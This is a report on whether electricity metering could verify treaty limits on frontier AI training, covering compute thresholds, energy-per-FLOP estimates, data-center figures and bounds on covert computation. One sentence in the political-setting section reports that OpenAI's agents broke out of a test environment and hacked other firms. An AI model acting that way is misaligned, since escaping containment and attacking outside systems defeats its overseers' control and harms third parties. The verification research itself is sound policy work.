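# Electricity metering as a verifiable limit on frontier AI training

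## What a limit on AI training would count, and why electricity is proposed

An electricity limit on AI training would be an agreement among states to cap the power or energy that data centers may use to build the most capable AI models of the day (frontier models), and to check one another's compliance by reading meters. No such agreement is in force. Researchers have drafted treaties that would cap training in other units, chiefly the number of calculations that go into a model, and several of these drafts include monitoring electricity use as supporting evidence. Whether meter readings could serve as more than supporting evidence depends on how AI systems use computing hardware and on exactly what a treaty limits.

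### Training, chips and data centers

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train the model, the developer runs data through it, measures the error in the result, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this many times. Most of this work usually happens in pre-training, a long first stage that uses broad data. A later stage, post-training, adapts the model to particular tasks. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question.

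Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplications and additions, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. AI chips perform enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. They are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. An "H100-equivalent" is the computing capacity of one H100, whatever hardware provides it. Developers usually gather chips in large data centers, which supply power, cooling and fast network links. They do this for efficiency, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out that they do not have to. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10,000 H100s with a facility of about 10 megawatts, or roughly one kilowatt per chip.

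### The quantities a treaty could limit

A treaty could cap the total FLOP that go into a model, the number of chips an operator holds, the rate at which those chips can compute (FLOP per second), the power a facility draws, or the energy it uses over a period. Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts or megawatts. Energy is power added up over time, so a facility that draws 10 megawatts for 100 days uses 24,000 megawatt-hours.

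*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes FLOP caps, which restrict total operations, from hardware caps, which restrict capacity. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, while 10,000 would need a little over a day. A hardware cap therefore does not limit the total for a developer who can wait, and a FLOP cap does not limit the size of the machine. An energy cap resembles a FLOP cap in this respect, and a power cap resembles a hardware cap.

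Total FLOP is also counted for a model, wherever and whenever the work took place, whereas a meter records the energy one site used over a given period, such as a month. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) includes in a fine-tuned model's total the computation of the model it started from. For a distilled model, which is trained on another model's outputs, the total also includes the computation of the larger model. To verify a limit using electricity, somebody would still have to connect the meter reading to a particular model and to the work that preceded it elsewhere.

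### Thresholds in existing proposals

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, or of computing capacity, above which a rule applies. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Four set numerical thresholds: Aaron Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025), and Aguirre's. The power figures below assume that each H100 performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and draws one kilowatt.

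| Proposal | Prohibited above (total training) | Prohibited above (computing rate) | Licensed or monitored above (total training) | Licensed or monitored above (cluster size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training | none | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s (about 16 kW) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10 MW) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 kW) |
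| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100 MW), for running models | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1 MW) |

The strict limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand, and they express different aims. The most powerful models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). A ban above 10²⁴ would forbid developers from repeating those training runs, while a ban above 10²⁷ would allow runs a hundred times larger.

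Existing law uses training compute thresholds to trigger duties, not bans. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A United States executive order of 2023 required reporting above 10²⁶ FLOP until the government revoked it in January 2025. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes treaty proposals as generally setting lower thresholds than these. This is true of the proposal by Scher and colleagues, but the other two proposals with a licensing level set it exactly at the European threshold and ban training outright only far above it.

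The last column matters most for an electricity limit. Sixteen H100s draw about as much power as a few homes at peak demand. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outside observers can find most 10-megawatt facilities, but that their ability to do so drops quickly below that size. Enforcing a treaty with a low threshold would require detecting loads that no grid operator would notice.

### Input limits, output limits and MRV

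An input limit caps what an activity uses, such as a fishing boat's engine power, while an output limit caps what it produces, such as the boat's catch or a factory's emissions. The drafters of AI treaties worry about dangerous capabilities, an output that nobody can measure reliably. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject tests of finished models as the primary threshold because such tests cannot account for every risk an advanced system might pose. They choose compute instead, as a "pragmatic, albeit indirect" stand-in that regulators can count and act on early. They acknowledge that a fixed threshold goes out of date, because developers need less computation to reach a given capability as algorithms improve.

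A FLOP threshold limits computation, which is an input to training. An electricity limit restricts an input to computation, so it depends on two uncertain links, one between electricity and computation and the other between computation and capability.

Any such limit also needs a system of measurement, reporting and verification (MRV) to establish what each party did. For electricity, a meter measures the load, the operator of the data center reports the readings and describes the work done, and a verifier checks both. The verifier may be a rival government or an international body, and it has to reach its conclusion without trusting the operator. Wasil and colleagues add that the system should be very likely to detect a violation, and should do so before the violator gains a meaningful advantage.

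### The attraction of electricity

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why policymakers favor regulating compute over data or algorithms. Large training runs need large, visible facilities, governments can deny access to advanced chips, and FLOP can be counted. Yet Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Counters built into the chips could provide that check, but they would take between 18 months and four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread. Utilities already meter power at the facility level, and Ansari rates power monitoring as deployable now for coarse detection.

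Electricity is also proposed because chips cannot run without it, whereas a developer can copy software and move staff. The amounts used are large enough to detect. Anthropic expected the American AI sector to need at least 50 gigawatts of capacity by 2028, and reported that model capabilities grow predictably with the compute and energy used in training. A meter at the edge of a site is less intrusive than an inspector with access to code, because its readings contain no model weights or training data.

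Electricity, however, is harder than chips to withhold from a violator. Only ASML makes the lithography machines that advanced chips require, and TSMC fabricates nearly all of the most advanced chips, so states that control those few firms can keep chips from a violator. They can't withhold electricity in the same way, because almost any country, and many companies, can generate it.

### Who proposes to monitor power, and for what

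Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include power monitoring as a way to find hidden facilities. These five are two treaty drafts, one by Scher and colleagues and one by Miotti and colleagues, and three studies of verification methods.

Wasil and colleagues make the broadest case for energy monitoring, which is one of their ten methods. They say a state could do this without the other side's permission, for instance by obtaining grid data through espionage. With permission, a verifier could install measuring devices. The verifier could then estimate the FLOP performed at a site from the energy that reaches it, and judge whether the site exceeds its permitted size. As a precedent, they cite economic research that compared China's reported growth with its energy use to see whether the official figures were too high. They expect coarse measurements to expose only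 large violations, and call for more research on estimating FLOP from energy use.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a narrower use of grid data. If states must declare their data centers, a verifier can compare the declarations with what it knows of the power system and look for omissions. They say facility-level power readings "reveal very little about the computations" inside. Even checking declarations this way carries a security risk, because a map of the grid is valuable to a military opponent. They suggest a secure procedure that would compare one side's declarations with the other side's estimates without showing either in full, but warn that each side might still learn more than the other intended.

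Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would put the main effort into tracking chips. They argue that developers may learn to train across many small sites, covert data centers may be hard to find, chips are closer to the regulated activity than buildings are, and the chip supply chain is narrow. They think classifying a chip's work from its power use is "likely difficult" when a state wants to deceive the verifier, but perhaps feasible if the verifier has temporary access to the code.

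*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes metering power inside the declared data center. The operator declares its workloads, and the verifier reruns a sample of them on computers that both sides trust. Power sensors provide an estimate of the site's total computation, which the declared work must add up to. This is one of six layers in the scheme, and it still requires suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and better models of how much power a given workload should draw. The meter is meant to guard against covert computation, meaning undeclared work at a monitored site. This use of metering is closer than grid surveillance to what an electricity limit would need.

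None of the thresholds in Koopmanschap and Barten's table is in watts or watt-hours. Continuations' blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* does propose a cap in such units, urging the United States and China to agree on how many gigawatts of additional data centers each may build. It argues that even a crude limit would considerably delay the next step in the race, AI systems that improve themselves, because that step depends on massive additions of capacity. Verification would follow the nuclear model, with declared sites, accounts of chips and memory, and inspections on short notice. Other countries could join and would be allowed to build capacity for their own populations. Because the cap applies to construction, operators could use existing data centers for whatever they liked, and the verifier would count buildings and their capacity without having to interpret meter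 readings.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a 2026 US Senate bill from Sanders, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes safety and labor laws. The bill defines these data centers partly by power. It covers sites that develop or run AI at scale, and also any site above 20 megawatts whose racks can each receive 20 kilowatts or whose equipment uses liquid cooling. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would monitor could run on the power of one such rack.

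### The political setting

These designs became politically relevant in the summer of 2026. On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to back international work on technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A few days later it had 1,324 signers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). The signers wanted the means to slow down if necessary and did not call for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" after the company's own agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked other firms (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's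 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Sanders cites two further statements from 2026 in the findings of the moratorium bill. Amodei said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI development if other countries slowed down too, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused.

### The case in six premises

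The argument that states could base a verifiable training limit on electricity rests on six premises.

1. Electricity tracks computation. A given amount of energy must correspond to a reasonably narrow range of FLOP, or a cap in megawatt-hours will be generous to some operators and harsh to others.
2. A trusted meter bounds the computation done. Even an operator who arranges the work as cleverly as possible must be unable to perform more of it than the reading allows.
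3. Readings reveal training. The same chips also run finished models and do scientific work. A treaty could avoid this premise by capping all electricity at AI data centers, but it would then restrict the use of existing models along with the training of new ones.
4. The agreement covers all relevant sites. This includes small sites that jointly train one model, sites in countries that have not joined, and sites that make their own power.
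5. The limit keeps its meaning over time. Better chips yield more FLOP per unit of energy, and better algorithms yield more capability per FLOP.
6. A breach brings a response. Somebody must have the authority to act on a suspicious reading, and must act before the operator has finished the model.

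## How much electricity a training run uses

To turn a limit in FLOP into a limit in electricity, a treaty's drafters would need to know how much energy each operation takes. The answer depends on the chips, the work and the building around them:

energy = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization) × facility power per chip

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak rate that goes into the calculations training requires. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Facility power per chip is the chip's own draw plus its share of the site's other power use, including the rest of the server, network switches, cooling, and losses in power conversion.

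An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% utilization and 1 kW of facility power (1,000 joules per second), it performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second and uses 2.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and uses about 69 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

| Total training | Energy | Average power over 100 days | H100s needed |
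|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.7 GWh | 0.3 MW | 290 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 GWh | 2.9 MW | 2,900 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 GWh | 29 MW | 29,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 694 GWh | 289 MW | 289,000 |

Whether a training run that breaks a compute limit stands out on a grid depends on how high the limit is. Outsiders can find most facilities that draw 10 MW or more. A developer could break the strictest proposed ban, at 10²⁴ FLOP, with a thirtieth of that power. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would reach 10 MW only if the developer finished it within a month.

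### Measured power and utilization

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the metered power draw of a server with eight H100s. The server drew 1.9 kW when idle, 7.9 kW while training a 13-billion-parameter language model, and 8.4 kW in a stress test. The manufacturer rates it at 10.2 kW. Training the language model therefore took about 1 kW per chip, excluding cooling and networking outside the server, so the figure in the worked example is somewhat low.

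They also trained the same image classifier twice, with the same number of passes over the same data. When the server processed 512 images at a time, it drew 4.7 kW and used 123 kWh. With 4,096 images at a time, it drew 6.3 kW but finished in a fifth of the time and used only 30 kWh. Changing this one software setting cut energy use by a factor of four, because in the slower run the chips were busy only 36% of the time and kept drawing power while idle.

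Energy followed computation much more closely in tests at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) adapted a 70-billion-parameter language model to a new task on 2, 4, 8 and 16 servers, each with four H100s. Average power rose in proportion to the number of servers, but 16 servers finished only 2.9 times as fast as two and therefore used almost three times the energy. But they also made 2.9 times as many passes through the data, so the energy per pass hardly changed. With the hardware and most settings fixed, energy was a good guide to the amount of computation but a poor guide to what the computation achieved.

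Power at a single moment is less informative than the total energy used. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator on 16 servers, the power draw varied between about 12 and 48 kW. A verifier would need to measure energy over the whole run or add up frequent power readings.

Utilization is harder to estimate than power because developers seldom publish it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. They assume 5–20% for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model produces attempts and learns from their scores. The range is lower because producing the attempts is a kind of inference and uses the chips less fully. At 1 kW per chip, these ranges imply 2.9 to 6.7 picojoules per FLOP for pre-training and 5 to 20 for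 reinforcement learning. The upper figures are probably too high, because a chip that is often waiting draws less than full power. Even so, under a treaty with one conversion factor, a developer who relied on reinforcement learning could do much less computation than one who put the same energy into pre-training.

### The same sum for current chips

Meta has published unusually detailed figures for a cluster of 83,000 GB200s, Nvidia's successor to the H100. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) reports a 150 MW budget for computing equipment, or 1.8 kW per chip. Meta planned about 300 kW of cooling and other mechanical load for every 2.7 MW of equipment, which brings the total to roughly 2 kW per chip. The GB200 can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization it uses 2 picojoules per FLOP, so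 a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 56 GWh, or 23 MW for 100 days.

The same power budget would have supported about 108,000 H100s. Each H100 accounts for about 1.5 kW when the whole site is included, so on the same assumptions they would use 3.9 picojoules per FLOP, well above the figure in the worked example. Consistent with this comparison, Meta projected that the GB200 cluster would have 1.9 times the training throughput of an H100 cluster on the same power.

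Power use per chip also depends on the building. The first cluster at Colossus 2, a site in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI, has about 110,000 GB200s. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in its profile *Colossus 2* that they need 239 MW before cooling, or 2.2 kW each. To estimate the power for a whole facility, Epoch usually multiplies the computing equipment's power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. That would put the total at 2.6 to 3 kW per chip, a third to a half more than at Meta. Some of the gap may be spare capacity, since Epoch estimates the power a site can draw and Meta deliberately runs its chips below their maximum.

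Differences between countries are larger. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 170 MW for the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.85 kW at Colossus 2. The estimates are rough, but a Chinese developer using Huawei's chips would apparently need more than twice as much electricity for the same computation. Equal caps in megawatt-hours would then give the United States more than twice the FLOP. Negotiators could correct for this with a separate conversion factor for each type of chip, but the verifier would have to know which chips each site holds, which electricity meters can't show.

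### Recent runs and today's largest sites

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 246 million H100-hours and 310 GWh of electricity. At the worked example's 2.5 picojoules per FLOP, it would have used 347 GWh, which is 12% more. The estimates are this close partly by luck, because Epoch's figures imply about 1.26 kW per chip and a utilization near 57%, both higher than the example assumes, and the two differences nearly cancel. Epoch calculated its electricity figure from chip-hours, and xAI has not published its electricity use, so the comparison does not test the example against a meter.

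For other models, Epoch AI has estimated the power their training drew:

| Model | Total training | Power during training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.7 MW |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 19 MW |
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 22 MW |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 110 MW |

Training DeepSeek-V3, among the strongest openly available models when it came out, drew less than 3 MW but would have broken a ban set at 10²⁴ FLOP. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a forecast by an electricity-industry research institute, estimated that the largest training runs of 2025 drew 100 to 150 MW. It forecasts that the largest runs will draw 1 to 2 gigawatts (GW) by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030.

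Sites of the size EPRI forecast for 2028 are already appearing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, as the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW for computing equipment. Colossus 2 followed with 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch expects about 80% of such estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

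Colossus 2 now has the computing capacity of about 1.1 million H100s. At 40% utilization, the site could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 26 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 minutes. A run that broke the strictest proposed ban could therefore account for less than a thousandth of the site's monthly electricity. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor all use the site, so even its total consumption can't be attributed to a single developer.

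### Capping power and capping energy

A power cap, like a cap on hardware, only slows a training run. Under a 29 MW cap, the developer in the worked example could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days and 10²⁷ FLOP in 1,000 days. An energy cap of 69 GWh would stop the run at 10²⁶ FLOP, whether the developer used 29 MW for 100 days or 290 MW for 10 days.

Training runs that use nearly the same total computation can draw very different amounts of power. Epoch AI puts the training total at 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Cosmos, a video model from Nvidia, and 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for EXAONE 4.0, a language model from the South Korean company LG. It puts their power draw at 13 MW and 0.7 MW, respectively. A 1 MW power cap would have blocked the Cosmos run as Nvidia carried it out, but not the EXAONE run.

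Slowing a training run can still be useful. EPRI found that the longest runs already exceeded 100 days, and expected even longer runs to bring diminishing returns and face competitive pressure. If a developer trains a model for three years, rivals may have overtaken it long before it is finished. But a treaty would slow the rivals too, weakening the competitive pressure against long runs.

An energy cap that renews each year doesn't limit the total compute used to train a model. With 69 GWh a year, a developer could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in one year, save the weights, and continue training the same model the next year. To limit the total, the verifier would have to add up the energy used to train that model across years.

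Power caps are easier to check from outside than energy caps, at least if they apply to a site's installed capacity. Epoch AI often estimates that capacity from cooling equipment visible in satellite images. The images do not show how much of the capacity an operator uses, or for how long, so checking an energy cap requires meters that run without interruption.

### Training, experiments and inference

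If either kind of cap applies to a whole site, it also limits work other than the final training run. Before that run, developers test ideas at smaller scale, generate data, and train models they never release. Afterwards, they use electricity to serve customers.

Final training runs account for a small part of what AI companies spend on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu compared this spending at three companies with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final runs made up 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the smaller Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The Chinese figures are uncertain because they combine spending disclosed in stock-market filings with estimates of the FLOP used to train each model, but all three companies spent most of the money on computing other than final runs.

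Spending is an imperfect guide to electricity use, but it should be a better guide to electricity than to FLOP, because a rented chip costs money and draws power for every hour it runs, however well the developer uses it. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, with more idle time and failed jobs. So experiments probably take a larger share of a company's electricity than of its FLOP.

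Inference uses much of the rest. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60 to 40. EPRI reports that OpenAI and Google have divided their power about equally between training and inference in recent years. If final training runs made up between a tenth and a quarter of Anthropic's research computing, as they did at the other three companies, they would account for only about 6–14% of all its computing.

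A cap on all AI electricity would cover even more computing. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the world's AI computing at tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, so a 100-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP would draw around 1% of that power. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so most of the load under a general cap would probably belong to companies that do not train frontier models.

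Some supporters of a treaty would welcome a limit on experiments, which developers use to find better algorithms. A limit on inference is harder to defend if the goal is to stop developers from training larger models. But a cap high enough to allow the usual inference and experiments would barely constrain training. A company that normally uses 6–14% of its electricity for final training runs could suspend everything else and, if its chips could work together, train a model with roughly 7 to 17 times the usual energy while staying under the cap.

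## How tightly a trusted meter bounds computation

The energy figures in the previous section come from operators who wanted to train efficiently and had no reason to mislead anyone. Even with such operators, converting between computation and power is inexact. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) predicted the power draw of H100 servers from the number of operations they performed, with an average error of 11.4%. A verifier must also plan for an operator who arranges the work to leave room for covert computation.

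Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much undeclared work an operator could do on the same chips as its declared work without pushing the meter reading above what honest work might explain. They assume in the verifier's favor that the meter is perfectly accurate, that the operator cannot tamper with it, and that the verifier has proof the declared work took place.

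### Why one reading fits many workloads

The model describes a chip's power draw as a straight line:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Overhead is the power the chip draws when it is not computing, for example through leakage current. Over a day or a month, the total energy is the energy per operation times the number of operations, plus the overhead energy. If the energy per operation were fixed, a verifier could subtract the overhead energy from the meter reading and divide by the energy per operation to get the number of operations.

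The energy per operation varies, and the operator controls most of what changes it. A chip uses energy when its transistors switch, so the energy per operation depends on how much circuitry switches and on the square of the supply voltage. The four main factors are the number format, the values of the data, where the data is stored, and the voltage.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the effect of the first three on an A100, Nvidia's predecessor to the H100. They ran matrix multiplications with a known number of operations, in 60 combinations of number format, data values and storage location. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of 25. Number format made the most difference, with 32-bit multiplication taking 13.5 times as much energy as 8-bit. The data values changed the energy by a factor of up to 1.88, since a matrix full of zeros makes few transistors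 switch. Fetching data from main memory instead of the chip's own cache added 4%, though it would add more in work that reads memory more often.

Other measurements support the finding that data values affect a GPU's power draw. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which an A100 drew 67% more power on average when multiplying matrices of random values than when multiplying matrices of the same size with fixed values. A second study cited there found power changes of nearly 40% and repeated some of its tests on an H100.

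Voltage rises with a chip's clock speed, which Kimpson and colleagues could not control on the cluster they used. They assumed from general device physics that this effect could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026), in *Green500*, measured an example on a Swiss university cluster of 320 H100s. When they lowered each chip's power limit from 700 to 450 watts, a standard benchmark ran 11% slower but used about 20% less energy. The same energy would have performed about a quarter more operations. Operators have ordinary commercial reasons to make such changes. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that, within a fixed power budget, more chips limited to 1,000 watts each would deliver 9% more computation than fewer chips at 1,200 watts.

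A meter records only total energy use, so a few operations that each use a lot of energy can produce the same reading as many that each use little. The reading cannot distinguish the two cases, however accurate the meter is.

### The computation that a reading cannot exclude

Kimpson and colleagues define β (beta) as the largest amount of covert computation that a meter reading cannot rule out, as a share of the machine's capacity. Capacity is the number of operations the chip could perform at its peak rate in the declared number format. If β is 0.1, the operator might have hidden work equal to a tenth of that capacity.

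Energy and chip time both limit covert work. To set the energy limit, the verifier first calculates the most energy the declared operations could plausibly have used. This is the number of operations times the highest plausible energy per operation, plus the highest plausible overhead. The verifier would accept a meter reading up to this level. But the declared work may have used as little energy as possible, and the difference between that minimum and the maximum could have powered covert operations. Dividing this difference by the least energy a covert operation could use gives the largest number of covert operations that the energy allows.

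The time limit is simpler. Declared work occupies the chip for at least part of the period, and covert work has to fit into the rest. Whichever limit is lower applies:

β(h) = min[s h + b, (1 − h) γ]

- h is the declared work as a share of the machine's capacity.
- s is the range of possible energy costs for a declared operation, divided by the lowest cost of a covert one.
- b is the covert work that uncertainty about the overhead could pay for, again as a share of capacity.
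- γ (gamma) is the chip's peak speed in the covert number format divided by its peak speed in the declared format.

For their main case, Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator declares 16-bit work and the verifier can confirm the format. Each declared operation then uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. To find the least energy a covert operation could use, they ran a fixed amount of declared work in a ten-second window, added varying amounts of 8-bit work, and measured how much the total energy rose. Each added operation used at least 0.51 picojoules, so s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 = 2.14.

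The overhead also varied, from 62.9 watts when the chip was cold to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. A 5% allowance for measurement error widens this range to 41.2 watts. Running at the A100's 16-bit peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second, at 0.51 picojoules per operation, would take 159 watts, so b = 41.2 / 159 = 0.26. The A100 runs 8-bit work at twice that rate, so γ = 2.

Increasing the declared work lets an operator hide more energy use but leaves less free time on the chip. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where β reaches its maximum of 1.16. β can exceed 1 because the chip performs 8-bit operations faster than the 16-bit operations that define its capacity. If declared work takes up 42% of a chip's capacity, the chip could have performed almost four times as many operations as its operator declared without the meter readings revealing it. Ordinary training, at 40% utilization,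 is close to this worst case, with a β of 1.11.

This upper bound may be too pessimistic. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the covert work can all use as little energy as possible at the same time, though perhaps no real schedule can achieve this. It also assumes that covert work runs at the chip's published peak speed. At the speeds the paper's own programs reached, the worst case falls to 0.91.

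Kimpson and colleagues tested how much of the bound covert work could reach by comparing pairs of runs with the same declared work and closely matched total energy, where one run in each pair also contained undeclared work. The largest covert load that passed the verifier's test was 0.41 of the machine's capacity, with declared work at 21.6%, compared with the formula's limit of 0.72 at that level of declared work. The true worst case for a meter combined with a format check therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

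The lower figure does not mean that an operator could hide that much useful training, because the covert operations in the test used 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros. In a separate experiment, realistic AI work used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. At that rate, the same energy would have been enough for covert work equal to about 9% of capacity.

### The choice of number format

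If covert work must also run in 16-bit format, the worst case drops from 1.16 to 0.66, because each covert operation then uses more energy and runs no faster than declared work. Kimpson and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption for someone secretly training a frontier model, since they do not see 8-bit integer training as a viable route to advanced capabilities.

Developments in low-precision training make the assumption less safe. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) mostly in a 4-bit floating-point format, with results close to those of 8-bit training. The run was substantial, though much smaller than a frontier run. Newer chips also gain more from switching to lower precision. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured four times as many operations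 per second in 4-bit as in 16-bit format. Setting γ to 4 and leaving the A100's other values unchanged would raise the worst case to 1.56. Blackwell's actual figure could be higher or lower, because nobody has measured its energy use in the same way.

### What additional checks would achieve

A verifier would normally have more information than a meter reading. Kimpson and colleagues add checks and assumptions one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place, and recalculate the bound:

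| What the verifier can rely on | Worst-case β | Can a verifier establish this today? |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted meter and a confirmed number format for declared work | 1.16 | Only with methods still in development |
| Re-running declared work at a known clock speed | 0.34 | No |
| Covert work that costs as much as measured AI work | 0.071 | No, this is an assumption about the operator |
| Chips that are in use throughout the period | 0.059 | No, this is also an assumption |

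Re-running declared work, as Baker and colleagues propose, also narrows the range of energy it might have used, because the verifier can measure the energy directly. For a training run, the verifier would repeat randomly chosen segments and check whether the results approximately match the operator's. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a verifier can reproduce the inference outputs of many Nvidia systems bit for bit without slowing them down, provided the operator records the hardware and software setup. Highly optimized training is harder to repeat exactly, according to *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a test that tolerates the small differences that hardware produces even when the operator is honest.

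Some uncertainty remains because the verifier and the operator have separate chips. Kimpson and colleagues assume that these differ by 0.05 picojoules per operation, which gives the bound of 0.34. When they repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2–3%, which would give a bound of 0.29 to 0.32. They use a difference of 0.2 picojoules to illustrate chips from different vendors, which raises the bound to 0.54.

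Larger samples suggest that a few percent may be optimistic. *PRISM* (2025) found that the time taken by the same kind of matrix multiplication varied by 1.6% to 14% across more than 20,000 Nvidia chips in production clusters. An earlier study of five computing centers, *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022), found average performance differences of 8% between chips of the same model. Both studies measured speed, not energy. If the energy used for the same computation also varied by 8%, the formula would give a bound of about 0.4 to 0.5.

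Clock speed is a more serious obstacle. The verifier can measure how much energy the declared work uses at one clock speed, but the operator may have run it at a different speed and voltage. Unless the verifier knows which speed the operator used, re-running the work barely tightens the bound, which stays at around 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest three solutions: chips that report their clock speed in a form the verifier can trust, a rule that locks the speed throughout the facility, or an antenna that detects the speed from the chips' electromagnetic emissions. None can be deployed yet, so every figure below about 1 in the table depends on a capability that verifiers lack.

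The largest remaining reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the operator wants useful results. The figure of 0.51 picojoules per operation comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing of value. To measure more realistic work, Kimpson and colleagues converted one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, to 8-bit format and ran real text through it. Each added operation used 2.54 picojoules in one configuration and 3.21 in another, so a given amount of hidden energy would allow only about a fifth as many operations. The researchers caution that other useful work might use less energy. The verifier can make this assumption without knowing the clock speed. Applying it to the original bound of 1.16, without any re-running, gives about 0.40, which still leaves out the unmeasured effect of voltage.

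The last step assumes the chips stay in use, which rules out the very low overhead of a cold chip and brings the bound to 0.059. Most of that still comes from uncertainty about overhead. If a trusted on-site sensor measured the overhead directly, the bound would fall to 0.030.

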